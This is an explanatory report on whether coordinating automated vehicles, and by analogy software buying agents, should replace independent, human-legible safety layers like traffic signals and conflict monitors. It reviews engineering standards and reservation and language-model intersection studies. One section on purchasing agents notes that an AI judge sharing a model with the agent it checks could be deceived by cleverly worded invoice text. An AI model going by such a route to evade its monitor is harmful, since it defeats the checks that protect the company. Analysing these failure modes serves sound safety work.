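# Should coordinating AI agents be allowed to remove independent, human-legible safety layers?

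## Traffic signals, fixed rules and coordination between agents

Automated vehicles can exchange radio messages to agree when each will cross a junction. Engineers call this coordination, and some have proposed that it replace traffic lights. Similarly, programs that buy goods, write code or move files for people could check one another's actions, replacing the fixed rules and people that check them today. Both changes would remove a safety layer, which is any device, rule or check that can prevent or limit an accident when something else has failed. In this report, an "agent" is a program, or a vehicle run by one, that senses, decides and acts for itself.

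If every car at a busy crossroads drove itself and carried a radio, the cars could time their approach so that each passed through a gap in the crossing traffic. A red light would then only delay them, and the city could remove the lights and save the cost of maintaining them.

Removing traffic lights could plausibly reduce delay. In their survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020) expected that control of individual vehicles could end the stops that traffic lights cause while keeping conflicting vehicles a safe distance apart. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) warned in its 2009 national manual on traffic control that needless or badly designed signals can cause excessive delay and widespread disobedience. Whether removing the lights should be allowed depends on what they do besides making cars wait.

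### What a traffic signal does

A standard crossroads has four approaches and twelve movements (left, straight on and right from each), whose paths meet at 16 points where two vehicles could collide. The signal controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet, keeps those paths apart in time by giving green to groups of compatible movements in turn. FHWA's *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* describes "barriers" in the programmed sequence that all the running movements must cross at the same moment, so that the two streets' greens cannot overlap. A fixed yellow follows each green, and at many junctions there is then a short interval when both the traffic losing its green and the traffic about to get one face red. Waiting cars cannot shorten the minimum time given to pedestrians to start walking. If the controller loses contact with the computer that sends it timing plans, it can fall back on its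 own stored schedule.

The lights also mean the same thing to everyone, including drivers, children on foot and police officers, and nobody needs a receiver to read them. People can tell when a signal has failed because it goes dark or flashes. A police officer can also take over the signal. The cabinets described in a City of Toronto (2017) maintenance procedure have a police compartment with switches for hand control and manual flashing.

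### The conflict monitor

The controller runs software, and faulty software could show green to both streets at once. A second device guards against this. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a primer from the regional council for Kansas City, describes it as additional hardware, present at all intersections, that overrides the controller when it detects an unsafe condition. Engineers call it a conflict monitor or a malfunction management unit, names that Washington State's transportation department treats as synonyms (WSDOT, 2024).

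1. A designer prepares a card with one diode for every pair of channels, a channel being the circuit that tells one movement to go. In Oregon DOT's *Traffic-Signal Design Manual* (2026), every pair counts as conflicting until somebody removes its diode. A standard monitor has 16 channels, which makes 16 × 15 ÷ 2 = 120 pairs. A forgotten diode therefore leaves the junction too strict, and a second office reviews the card.
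2. The monitor measures voltage on the circuits that feed the lamps, so it checks what the street is being shown, whatever the controller's software has recorded. Oregon DOT has it compare the greens, the walk signals and the flashing yellow arrows. It leaves out the reds and yellows, because a driver who stops by mistake should not hit anyone.
3. If two conflicting circuits are live together for long enough, the monitor registers a fault. Specifications from City of Winnipeg in 2010 put the threshold between 200 and 250 milliseconds, and cite a Californian range of 200 to 500. That is less time than most drivers need to react.
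4. A relay in the monitor drops out. It draws current while all is well and releases on a fault, so that cutting its power has the same effect as detecting a conflict. Other relays then disconnect the lamps from the controller and connect them to a separate flasher.
5. The greens go dark and the reds or yellows flash. Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), part of California's traffic manual, requires the flasher to be independent and to keep going even if someone removes the controller, the monitor or both. Texas goes further on colour: in TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, a malfunction should produce flashing red on every approach.
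6. The junction flashes until a technician has dealt with the fault. In Toronto the technician resets the monitor under manual flash, waits for a break in the traffic, steps the lights through yellow to all red, and only then hands control back to the controller.

This is a fail-safe design, meaning that a failure leads to a safe state. It also limits the harm an attacker can do. In *Green Lights Forever*, Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) describe breaking into a working signal network in Michigan by radio, with the road agency's permission. They could change the lights on command but could not produce conflicting greens, because the monitor would have switched the junction to flashing lights. The monitor protects lives at the junction but does much less to keep traffic moving, since they could still have turned every light red or deliberately tripped the monitors faster than technicians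 could drive out to reset them.

*Automated Road Traffic Congestion Detection and Alarm Systems* (2016) says the monitor held because its list of safe signal combinations is on a circuit board, where software flaws can't affect it. That is true of the board, but it probably overstates how isolated the whole device is, since WSDOT's test procedure has technicians unplug network cables from the front of monitors that have them.

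The monitor has weak points of its own. NCDOT's *2018 Conflict Monitor Programming*, a wiring sheet from North Carolina, shows that removing any jumper allows its two channels to run together, so one removed by mistake would hide a real conflict. Jefferson County's *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic*, a help page for residents, warns that gusts and collisions occasionally twist a signal head until it faces the wrong road. A voltage check will not detect that. Flashing lights only warn drivers, and a power cut can leave no flash at all. *MalLight* (2024), which proposes a way for neighbouring signals to compensate for a broken one, cites a study of driver behaviour in which malfunction flash failed to remove the danger.

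Once the monitor has acted, drivers have to sort out the crossing themselves. They can do this because they know from the flashing red light that the ordinary rules no longer apply. FHWA also allows for human judgement in preventing conflicting lights. In an official interpretation, FHWA (2011) recommended conflict monitors even for the portable signals used at roadworks, unless a flagger on the spot or some other adequate means prevents such conflicts.

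### External, independent, legible

Arguments about removing a safety layer often fail to distinguish three properties. A safety layer is external if it is outside the agents it restrains. It is independent if it does not share their inputs, software, communication links or controller. It is human-legible if the people affected can read it without special equipment, act on it, and see when it is broken.

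A safeguard can be external to the cars and still depend on the system it is meant to check. *SECREDAS* (2023), the report of a research project on secure automated driving, includes a test in which a hacker makes a junction broadcast green for all directions. An algorithm detects the contradiction, and a roadside radio unit then sends the traffic lights a request to switch to flashing. But the algorithm relies on messages from the signal system, and the remedy passes through that same system, which is under attack. *SECREDAS* acknowledges that the flashing cannot be guaranteed. The algorithm would presumably miss an attack that altered the lamps but not the broadcast. Until the lamps change, a pedestrian without a receiver also cannot tell that the roadside unit has sent a request.

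A car's emergency brake with its own radar and processor may be independent of the program that negotiates the crossing, but it is part of the car and nobody outside can read it. The conflict monitor is external and independent, but it sits in a locked cabinet, few passers-by know it is there, and people can see its effect only through the lamps. If the city takes down the lamps, it loses the display, the place where the monitor does its checking, and a way to warn people to take care.

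Engineers can restore some of the properties of traffic signals without the others. Adding a second computer with its own sensors to a signal-free junction would restore independence, but a person at the kerb would be no better informed. People could read a display board driven by the same program that directs the cars, but it would repeat the program's mistakes.

### Four ways to run the junction

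The mildest arrangement adds coordination but leaves the lights in control of right of way. The junction broadcasts what its lights show and when they will change, cars adjust their speed, and the controller may use data from the cars to improve its timing. The broadcast creates a new hazard, since a car might receive green while the lamp shows red. Published designs handle this by extending the existing conflict monitor. In Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring*, a specification for connected junctions, a mismatch between the broadcast and the lamps sends the signals into flashing yellow and stops the broadcast. Florida DOT's *conflict monitor status*, an entry in its design framework for connected roads, covers the same fault and compares the response to that of an ordinary conflict monitor. The details still need work, because the Iteris text has all sides flash yellow, whereas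 Caltrans permits flashing yellow on several approaches only where they do not conflict.

The second arrangement replaces the lights with an intersection manager, a roadside program that grants or refuses each vehicle a reservation, which is permission to occupy part of the junction for a stated time. The manager is external to the cars, but now it needs checking too. A conflict monitor works because someone can list every dangerous combination in advance, at most 120 pairs on a standard unit, and fix the list in hardware. Reservations can't be listed this way, because whether two of them conflict depends on where each car will be at each moment, which depends on speeds, vehicle lengths and braking. A second device could check the manager's grants, but it would have to be a computer that predicts motion, and verifying it would take far more work than verifying the conflict monitor's card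 of diodes.

Vehicles could also negotiate directly with each other, without a manager. This would remove the roadside computer as a single point of failure, but it would also remove the last component outside the vehicles. Safe crossing would then depend on every car running a compatible protocol, receiving the others' messages and sending accurate ones.

A hybrid system keeps traffic lights for human drivers and pedestrians, while automated vehicles may claim gaps by radio. Zhong and colleagues describe such "semi-autonomous" schemes as transitional, for the years when people and machines share the road, because few signal-free designs can handle cars with human drivers. A hybrid gives up some of the speed of a signal-free design, but a conflict monitor can still check the lights, although it cannot check movements that cars arrange by radio alone.

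### The same choice for software agents

A company that lets a software agent buy its supplies faces a version of this choice. Today it would normally put several checks on the agent. A rule layer, a set of fixed rules written by people that allow or block actions, might block payments to any account not on a list. A manager must approve orders above a certain sum. A log records what the agent did, and the bank declines charges over a monthly limit. All of these checks take time, and the approvals take the most.

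The proposal to streamline a company's purchasing rules resembles the plan to replace a junction's traffic signals with coordination between vehicles. Under the proposal, a second agent reads and approves each order, or the buyer's and seller's agents settle the terms and vouch for each other. A language model that reads a proposed action and decides whether to allow it acts as an AI judge. A company can add such a judge while keeping its existing rules, just as a junction can add coordination while keeping its signals. It can also replace the rules with the judge.

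The same three properties distinguish the cases here. The bank's limit is external and independent, and anyone in the accounts department can read it because it is a single number. A log that the agent writes about itself is legible but not independent. An AI judge is external to the buying agent, but if both run on the same model and read the same invoice, clever wording in it might deceive both. The judge's reasons may seem legible because they are in fluent English, but a manager can't quickly tell whether they are sound, whereas a driver can see at a glance that a traffic light is out.

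A traffic engineer can list every pair of movements that must never run together at a junction, but nobody can list everything a software agent might do wrong. Fixed rules will therefore cover only part of the danger in software, so the case for adding a judge that can handle unforeseen actions is stronger there than on the road. This does not justify removing the rules, because they still catch the cases that people did foresee.

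### Where things stand in December 2026

No public junction appears to let ordinary traffic cross by vehicle coordination without signals. The evidence is indirect but consistent. California's rules of January 2026 still call for a conflict monitor and an independent flasher at every traffic signal, and Oregon DOT's manual of the same month still has designers mark up a diode card for each new cabinet. Research on smarter control also keeps existing safety limits in place. *MDRC* (September 2026) presents a method for keeping signals running well when their sensors fail, and its tests on real control equipment left the commercial controller's safety constraints in force. Zhong and colleagues thought in 2020 that the move to a fully connected and automated fleet could take decades. Vehicle automation has advanced since then, but a junction without lights needs every arriving vehicle to be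 automated.

It also needs radios, which have spread slowly. V2X, short for "vehicle to everything", is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or other road users. The United States reserved a band for it in 1999. In December 2016 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring vehicle-to-vehicle radios in new cars. In 2020 the communications regulator gave more than half of the band to Wi-Fi and similar uses. The department withdrew its proposal in 2023. Its deployment plan of August 2024 aimed for V2X on a fifth of the national highway system by 2028 and on all of it by 2036. These targets are for roadside equipment, which doesn't help a driver whose car has no radio.

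With so little coverage, a city can use only coordination on top of signals or the hybrid on an ordinary street. The other two arrangements, a manager and negotiation between vehicles, could not communicate with older cars, and most cyclists and pedestrians carry no device that could respond.

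## Simulations of intersections without signals

Almost all the evidence for removing traffic lights comes from computer simulations, because no city can yet run an ordinary street this way. Most of these simulations build on a method that Dresner and Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, introduced in *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004). In this method, simulated cars book their passage through an intersection.

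Dresner and Stone make the best case for removal in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008). They point out that much of traffic control allows for human limits. Lights leave a gap between greens so that slow or impatient drivers can clear the junction. Signs are bright and simple so that people can spot and understand them, and speed limits and following distances make up for slow reactions. A computer that judges distance precisely and reacts almost at once needs few of these allowances. Dresner and Stone argue that once most cars have such a driver, keeping the old controls wastes everyone's time.

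They set eight requirements for a replacement:

- Each vehicle drives itself, since a central computer driving all of them would be a single point of failure.
- Vehicles and junction exchange few messages and little data.
- Vehicles need only sensors that already exist.
- All makers can use one simple, open protocol.
- Every car gets across eventually.
- A city can introduce the system junction by junction, with few automated cars at first, and each step improves traffic.
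- Vehicles that follow the protocol do not collide, and a lost message costs time but never causes a crash.
- Vehicles lose as little time as possible.

Dresner and Stone say that traffic lights and stop signs already meet every requirement on their list except the last, efficiency. They expect automated cars to crash less, and they note that between 25% and 45% of collisions happen at junctions, but they blame drivers for these and rarely the lights. A city could therefore keep its lights and still get the safety benefit of automated driving, so the case for removing them depends on reducing delay. The list also omits an independent check on the new system and a way for people at the kerb to see who has right of way, both of which signals provide.

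### How a car reserves its path

In the 2008 version an intersection manager handles each car as follows.

1. The approaching car sends a request with its arrival time, speed, intended turn, size, and ability to accelerate and brake.
2. The manager treats the junction as a square grid of tiles. It simulates the car's path across the grid and notes which tiles the car would cover at each moment.
3. If another car already holds one of those tiles at that moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation, which includes the acceleration the car must keep to while crossing.
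4. A rejected car slows down and asks again. It may not enter without a confirmation, so a lost message leaves it waiting outside.
5. A car that can't keep its reservation cancels it. A car that has crossed reports this, and the manager frees its tiles.

The manager takes requests in the order they arrive, a rule called first come, first served.

In a small example, a junction 10 metres square has one lane each way, with traffic on the right, and is divided into four equal tiles named by compass direction. Car A is heading north and crosses the south-east tile, then the north-east. Car B is heading west and crosses the north-east tile, then the north-west. Each car is five metres long and travels at a steady 10 metres per second, so it occupies each tile for one second, from when its nose enters until its tail leaves. Car A requests an arrival time of 10.0 seconds, and Car B requests 10.8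 seconds.

| Tile | Car A | Car B, first request | Car B, second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-east | 10.0–11.0 s | – | – |
| North-east | 10.5–11.5 s | 10.8–11.8 s | 11.8–12.8 s |
| North-west | – | 11.3–12.3 s | 12.3–13.3 s |

The manager confirms A's request. It rejects B's first request because both cars would be on the north-east tile between 10.8 and 11.5 seconds. B slows down and asks for 11.8 instead, which the manager confirms. B loses one second but does not have to stop.

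Real cars never arrive exactly on time, so Dresner and Stone's manager adds margins in case a car is slightly early, late or off its line. Tiles at the edge of the junction get a longer margin, because a fast car leaving the junction could otherwise hit a slow one that had just turned in front of it.

The simulated systems deliberately route cars through the junction so close together that a car following its normal driving rules would treat the situation as a likely collision. The car can't react normally to its sensors there and has to rely on the manager's instructions instead. The method's efficiency thus depends on suspending two safeguards, the lights and the car's own response to what it detects.

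The simple rule also caused unintended jams. In the early simulator, which did not let cars accelerate inside the junction, a grid with an odd number of rows made cars travelling in opposite directions compete for the middle row. A car that slowed down held its tiles for longer, which slowed the next car more, and in heavy traffic the junction eventually locked up. In another case, cars further back in a queue kept reserving space that the front car needed. Dresner and Stone fixed this by multiplying each car's arrival speed by the time left until arrival to estimate its distance from the junction, then refusing reservations to cars that seemed to be behind one still waiting.

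### Delay compared with lights and stop signs

Delay here means the extra time a trip takes because of the junction. In their 2004 tests, Dresner and Stone had a car appear on each approach about every 20 seconds. With one lane each way, the average delay was 0.016 seconds under reservations and 5.8 seconds at a light with a 20-second cycle. With six lanes each way, the figures were 0.025 and 5.4 seconds. They therefore claimed that reservations can perform "two to three hundred times better" than lights.

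The ratio is so large mainly because one of the two numbers is close to zero. A formula in the same paper shows why a fixed-time light can't get there. Suppose the light repeats every *P* seconds and is green for a share α of that time. A car arriving at random meets a red with probability 1 − α, and then waits on average half of the red period, or (1 − α)*P*/2. Multiplying the two gives

average delay = ½(1 − α)²*P*,

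even if no other car is on the road. With *P* at 20 seconds and half the cycle green, that is 2.5 seconds, and braking and pulling away add more. A lone car with a reservation loses nothing. In absolute terms, the saving in these tests was between five and six seconds a car.

In heavy traffic, when about one car a second tried to enter on each approach, every traffic light tested had jammed, while reservations on a two-by-two grid of tiles still added less than a tenth of a second of delay. The full 2008 simulator allowed turns and had three lanes each way with a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour. Dresner and Stone found an average delay there of at most 0.35 seconds, never more than a second above an imaginary ideal in which cars drive straight through one another. A computerised stop sign delayed cars about three seconds more than the ideal in light traffic, and much more as traffic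 grew.

The manager can also imitate a traffic light by confirming only arrivals that fall within a virtual green period. So in principle, a reservation system never has to perform worse than the signal it replaces, if someone picks the right rule for each junction.

### Crossing without a manager

Installing an intersection manager at every small crossroads would be expensive. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes a system for quiet junctions in which cars agree among themselves on the order of crossing, so the city doesn't have to install anything.

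The protocol has two messages. A car within 75 metres of the junction broadcasts a "claim" to a path and a period of time, and repeats it until it has crossed. It can withdraw the claim with a "cancel". Where two claims conflict, every car applies the same rules. A car already stopped at the junction has priority over one that is still moving. Between two moving cars, the one that would leave the junction first has priority. Between two stopped cars, priority goes to the one on the right, then to one going straight on, then to the one with the lower vehicle identification number. No car may enter until it has broadcast its claim for at least 0.4 seconds.

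In simulations with one lane each way, most cars crossed without slowing when fewer than 0.3 cars a second arrived in total. The system could handle about 0.7 cars a second, twice as many as a four-way stop. At quiet times, the stop sign delayed cars by an average of about 3 seconds and the traffic light by about 18.

That last figure makes the light look worse than it needs to. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues chose the best of ten timing patterns, but it gives each of the four approaches its own 10 seconds of green and 3 of yellow, so a car may have to wait through three other greens. By Dresner and Stone's formula, the resulting delay is about 17 seconds. It would be about 5 if opposite approaches ran together with the same timings, although cars turning left would then have to find gaps. The comparison with the stop sign, which this system would replace, is fairer. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues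 left for future work the question of how the system performs when radio messages fail. That question matters more here than with a manager, because a car that receives no conflicting claim treats the junction as free.

### How much traffic a junction can carry

Simulations show how one design performs under chosen conditions. Tachet, Santi and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems*, instead used queueing theory to derive limits for two crossing single-lane roads, where cars arrive at random and each receives a slot.

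The result depends on how soon the junction is ready for the next car. This takes a short time *T*₁ if the car comes from the same road, and a longer time *T*₂ if it comes from the other road, because the gap must then be long enough for a car to stop. The difference is about 1.5 seconds in this setting, whereas a traffic light loses 5 to 8 seconds each time it changes.

If both roads carry equal traffic and cars cross first come, first served, the next car comes from the other road half the time. The average slot lasts (*T*₁ + *T*₂)/2, so the junction can pass 2/(*T*₁ + *T*₂) cars a second. If the manager instead lets *k* cars through from one road and then *k* from the other, it needs the long gap only once per group, and capacity rises to *k*/((*k* − 1)*T*₁ + *T*₂). With *T*₁ set to one second for illustration, first come, first served passes about 0.57 cars a second and groups of ten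 pass about 0.87. As groups grow, capacity approaches 1/*T*₁, that of a road with no junction.

Tachet and colleagues found that grouping could eventually double the capacity of a fixed-time light, while first come, first served did only marginally better than the light. Both rules reduced average delay. At 0.3 cars a second, it was 5.5 seconds with the light, 1.1 with first come, first served, and just under 1 with grouping. At 0.49 cars a second, when the light was nearly saturated, it was 100, 5 and 2.6 seconds respectively. A later simulation of their method, in *Basic Simulation Environment for Highly Customized Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Kinematic Scenarios*, reached its limit at between 650 and 750 vehicles an hour in each lane.

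So most of the extra capacity comes from letting cars through in batches, as a traffic light does. Coordination greatly reduces the time lost when switching between batches. Batching also means giving up strict order of arrival. In *Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows*, Ghori, Adil and colleagues (2025) found that when their controller had to preserve this order, fewer groups formed and efficiency fell.

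### Where reservations do worse than signals

The junctions in these studies had the same number of lanes on every approach. *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) examines junctions where a main road meets a side street.

In their simplest example, the main road has three lanes and the side street has one. In six seconds the junction can pass either six cars from the main road or two from the side street. Cars arrive at those rates on both roads for 12 seconds, and then no more come. A sensible signal lets all 12 main-road cars through without delay while the four side-street cars each wait 12 seconds, for a total delay of 48 seconds. First come, first served lets three main-road cars and one side-street car through every six seconds. Eight cars are then delayed 6 seconds and four are delayed 12, for a total of 96 seconds.

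Delay doubles because the rule gives every car equal weight, even though a car crossing from the side street blocks all three lanes of the main road and takes up space that three main-road cars could have used.

In another example, six cars travel close together, as a platoon, along a main road through junction A towards junction B, while two cars approach B on a long, empty side street. All eight would reach B at the same moment. The side-street cars can predict their arrival early, so they book space at B at 6 seconds. The platoon can't book until it has passed A, at 12 seconds, because something at A, such as a jaywalker, might still hold it up. By then the space is taken, and all six cars wait 6 seconds, for a total delay of 36 seconds. Signals timed in sequence would have let the platoon through and delayed only the two side-street cars, for a total of 12 seconds. A longer side street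 would give its cars a bigger head start in booking.

Levin and colleagues also show that reservations can change which routes people choose. If drivers each take their own quickest route, replacing one signal with reservations can draw in so much traffic that the queue grows without limit. On two realistic networks built from regional planners' data, reservations did worse than signals. In a doctoral dissertation, Levin (2017) found such problems in the network around Lamar and 38th Street in Austin. On Austin's downtown grid, where the crossing streets are more alike, reservations reduced travel times significantly.

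Defenders can reply, largely correctly, that this is a fault of first come, first served. Levin (2017) argued in *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles* that having cars request reservations for the manager to accept or reject had severely limited efficiency in earlier simulations, and proposed that the manager assign reservations itself. Auctions are another option, though much of their benefit may have little to do with bidding. In *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, Levin and Boyles traced it to a random element that gives longer queues a larger share of the junction. A better rule helps at a single junction but does not settle which junctions should lose their signals, since drivers will change routes in response. *Optimal Placement of Reservation-Based Intersections in Urban Networks* therefore looks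 for the best mix of signals and reservations across a city. Given the paradoxes, that approach seems right, and it rules out removing signals everywhere on the basis of delay figures from single junctions.

### A language model that assigns right of way

Recent designs replace the simple rule with AI. In *LIDSA*, Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah (May 2026) had a language model decide which vehicle goes first at an intersection without signals. They tested it in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator that models each vehicle separately. They removed the lights but put two other layers behind the model.

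The language model gives each approach to the intersection one of three roles: "clear" to proceed, "yield" to give way, or "share", which lets two crowded approaches with conflicting paths move at the same time at reduced speed. It bases these roles on a description of the leading car on each approach, including its intended turn, its priority class and the queue behind it. It never steers or sets a speed. Since an answer takes a second or two, the system queries the model while cars are still up to 400 metres away. The system also stores each answer and reuses it when a similar situation recurs, which makes it fast but would also repeat any mistaken answer. At medium traffic, the model handled only about 19 queries in the simulated hour, and nearly 1,600 were met with stored answers.

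A conventional program, which always gives the same output for the same input, calculates the cars' speeds from their roles. For a car that must yield, it divides the car's distance from the stop line by the time the other car needs to arrive and clear the junction. If the other car needs 8 seconds and the yielding car is 80 metres away, the yielding car travels at 10 metres per second and reaches the line just as the junction clears. The program allows for an additional safety margin, but Lakas and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments.

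The watchdog is separate code that also uses a grid of tiles. If two vehicles with conflicting paths are on the same tile, it slows the later one to 2 metres per second until the tile is clear. It does not rely on the language model or the stored answers, and Lakas and colleagues say it prevents collisions even when those are wrong. That is hard to accept because the control loop runs only once a second. In that time, a car at the simulated speed limit covers almost 14 metres, and the area where paths cross is 12 metres wide, so a car could pass through it between two checks. The watchdog also acts only once both vehicles are on the same tile, which may be too late.

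Lakas and colleagues compared the system with four others at three levels of traffic:

| Average delay per vehicle | Low traffic | Medium traffic | High traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time signal | 25.1 s | 203.7 s | 360.4 s |
| Adaptive signal | 24.1 s | 199.2 s | 344.7 s |
| Reservations | 15.1 s | 87.2 s | 287.0 s |
| Speed advice from a virtual signal | 23.8 s | 72.9 s | 264.1 s |
| LIDSA | 10.5 s | 22.2 s | 261.7 s |

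The headline reduction of 89.1% is for medium traffic, compared with the fixed-time signal. In high traffic the reduction was 27.4%, and the average car was still delayed by more than four minutes.

The medium-traffic signal is a poor baseline. Lakas and colleagues calculated that it was running at 63% of its capacity, yet its delays exceeded three minutes, which should not happen at that load. It served 1,417 vehicles in the hour at medium traffic and 1,401 at high traffic, so it must already have been full at medium traffic. Turning cars may have blocked the only lane, which the capacity calculation does not account for. The reservation system was also at a disadvantage, because its cars could book only within 60 metres of the junction. LIDSA probably does beat these alternatives, but part of the 89.1% is due to the signal's poor performance.

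The study tested failure only to a limited extent. Before the traffic runs, the researchers put 20 scenarios to five language models, with repeats, making 67 calls to each. The model they chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reasoned correctly 99.3% of the time and never assigned an unsafe role. Even if all 67 calls had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of unsafe assignments of around 4%. The traffic runs did not include deliberately wrong answers, lost messages or cars that did not keep to their assigned speeds. Lakas and colleagues do not report how often the watchdog acted or whether any vehicles collided.

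According to the paper, if the language model fails to answer within 30 seconds, every approach near the junction gets "clear". No query timed out in the tests, so this never happened. The default is still the opposite of the fail-safe conflict monitor's, because a fault gives everyone permission to go, with only the watchdog to keep them apart.

### Planning every car's path

In *DSIP* (June 2026), Hu, Peng and colleagues went further and planned the cars' whole paths. Their planner uses a diffusion model, a type of AI that refines random noise step by step, here into a smooth path for one car. A search program then checks the paths for conflicts. When it finds one, it forbids the cars involved from being near that spot at that time, and the model generates new paths for them. The system updates the plan every 0.4 seconds, and a planning query takes about 8 milliseconds on a laptop-class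 computer.

In 450 runs covering roads with four to eight lanes and five levels of traffic, no two cars came within 1.5 metres of each other, the threshold for a collision warning. In the heaviest traffic, cars averaged 9 to 10 metres per second, compared with less than 3 with every signal tested.

On safety, the simulation showed only that the planner's paths did not conflict with each other. It moved each car directly to its next planned position, so no car could skid, brake late or drift from its path. It also assumed perfect radio communication. Hu and colleagues say they sought an upper bound on performance under ideal conditions. They still recorded three cases of braking beyond the simulator's emergency threshold. A real car might not have been able to brake that hard, and would then not have been at its planned position.

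Hu and colleagues' comparison also has weaknesses. They ran three machine-learning signal controllers without retuning them for the task, and at the highest densities several did worse than ordinary fixed-time lights. They attribute this to the limits of signals in general, but poor tuning would also explain it. They did not compare their planner with any reservation method, so their results can't show how much the diffusion model adds to Dresner and Stone's earlier work.

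### Compliance, pedestrians and the missing comparison

All these designs depend on cars following instructions. Dresner and Stone guarantee only that vehicles following the protocol won't collide with each other, barring gross malfunction. They argue that no stronger guarantee is possible, since a suicidal driver can swerve into oncoming traffic today. That is true, but a reservation intersection leaves less room for error than one with lights, because it gains speed by removing the seconds that lights keep between conflicting streams of traffic.

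Most of these studies leave out pedestrians. Lakas and colleagues and Hu and colleagues simulated only vehicles, at one isolated junction, and Tachet and colleagues also limited their analysis to vehicles. Dresner and Stone propose a push-button signal for pedestrians, which would mean keeping some of the lights, but the delays they report for full automation don't include anyone using it. Pedestrians could add a lot of delay. A road with three lanes each way is about 21 metres wide, so a person walking at a normal pace of 1.2 metres per second needs 17 or 18 seconds to cross it. Cars whose paths they cross would have to wait, and the average delay would not stay at a third of a second if this happened often.

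Nearly every study compares coordinated cars without lights to uncoordinated cars with lights, so the figures combine the benefit of coordinating with the benefit of removing the signal. A city deciding whether to remove its lights needs to know what it would lose by coordinating the cars and keeping the lights. Dresner and Stone simulated something close to this, the hybrid of lights and reservations. Delays fell at every step as the share of human drivers shrank, but stayed slightly above the level without working lights. Only that remaining difference in delay can count in favour of removal, and neither of the 2026 studies measured it.

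## Experiments with lost messages and broken-down vehicles

The delay figures for signal-free intersections come mostly from runs in which messages arrived and every car finished its crossing. On a real street, some messages would go missing and some cars would break down, and the two failures need different remedies. A car that misses a message can still brake, but a car with a burst tyre may have its instructions and be unable to follow them, while other cars still have permission to pass through the spot where it has stopped.

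### Why a lost message usually costs only time

Dresner and Stone protected their reservation method against lost messages by having each sender assume the less convenient possibility. A car that has sent a request assumes that the manager did not receive it and that it has no permission, so it prepares to stop. A manager that has sent a confirmation assumes the car received it, so it keeps the tiles reserved. If the confirmation is lost, the car is delayed by a few seconds and the reserved tiles go unused.

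This design avoids the two generals problem. Two separated armies will win only if they attack together. Their generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at nine" but can't know whether the message arrived. The second sends a reply and can't know whether the reply arrived. A reply to that reply has the same problem.

Computer scientists proved in 1975 that no fixed number of messages solves this. If some exchange did, the sender of its last message couldn't tell whether it arrived and would have to attack either way. The receiver would then have to attack either way too, or the plan would sometimes fail, so the last message would be unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to every earlier message, so the generals would have to agree on a time without communicating, which is absurd. Sending more messengers makes disagreement less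 likely but never rules it out.

A reservation system avoids this problem because it doesn't need both sides to be certain. The dangerous mistake is a car entering on a reservation that the manager has not recorded, and the manager prevents this by recording each reservation before confirming it.

This protection covers lost permissions but not lost warnings. Dresner and Stone (2008) explain in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* that the manager cannot reliably cancel a reservation. A car has no incentive to acknowledge a message that cancels its passage, and without an acknowledgement the manager must assume the car is still coming. When something goes wrong inside the junction, the manager therefore has to warn cars that already have permission, and a car that misses the warning drives in.

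A long radio failure would also leave everyone waiting, with no flashing red light to tell people to take turns. Waiting can do harm. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) analysed publicly documented incidents in which automated vehicles stopped because they were uncertain, in *When Stopping Fails*. The stopped vehicles obstructed traffic, interfered with emergency crews and made access harder for passengers and pedestrians.

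### Agreeing without a manager

Cars that negotiate directly have no manager to keep the record, so they need to agree among themselves. *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou, 2017) describes a method for two cars that can each miss an unknown number of messages in a row.

Both cars broadcast in rounds a tenth of a second long. As a car nears the last point where it could still stop, it sends an "enter" message with its lane, intended exit and expected time to the intersection. If it receives no such message from the other car, it starts braking hard enough to stop before their paths cross. The cars apply a shared rule only after each has received the other's message and an acknowledgement of its own. Under that rule, if their paths conflict, the car that would arrive sooner goes first, and they break ties by identification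 number. The other car waits for an "exit" message.

If the unluckier car misses *f* messages in a row, agreement takes

2 × ⌈*f*/2⌉ + 3 rounds,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With no losses that is 0.3 seconds, and with three it is 0.7. Savic and colleagues combined this with measurements of car radios on General Motors test roads. By their fitted curve, about 88% of messages get through at 200 metres in open country, and 77% where there are obstacles such as tunnels and bridges. At 400 metres the figures are about 78% and 59%. Even so, the expected delay stayed well below the few seconds a crossing takes, unless losses came in very long runs, as they might behind a large truck.

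The two generals problem remains. One car can receive the final acknowledgement while the other misses it, so the first acts on the agreement and the second brakes. This should be safe because the car in doubt stops, but the worked examples don't cover this case, since they all begin with a lost "enter" message. Savic and colleagues also assume that messages eventually arrive, that no car sends false messages, and that each car receives at least one message from the other beforehand. A car that has received nothing can't distinguish a dead radio from an empty road. For a permanently broken link, they advise using several technologies that operate independently.

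*Aiding Autonomous Vehicles with Fault-tolerant V2V Communication* (Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou, 2017) builds that advice into a second design. Each car drives by its own cameras and radar and uses the radio only to cross faster. After more than *F* missed messages, it stops transmitting and relies on its sensors alone, which causes the other cars to do the same. For up to 2*F* + 2 rounds, some cars may be following the radio agreement while others follow their sensors. With *F* set to 30, as in most of the calculations, that period lasts 6.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 86 metres. Setting *F* to 15 would roughly halve that time, and cars would still cross by radio in at least 95% of cases.

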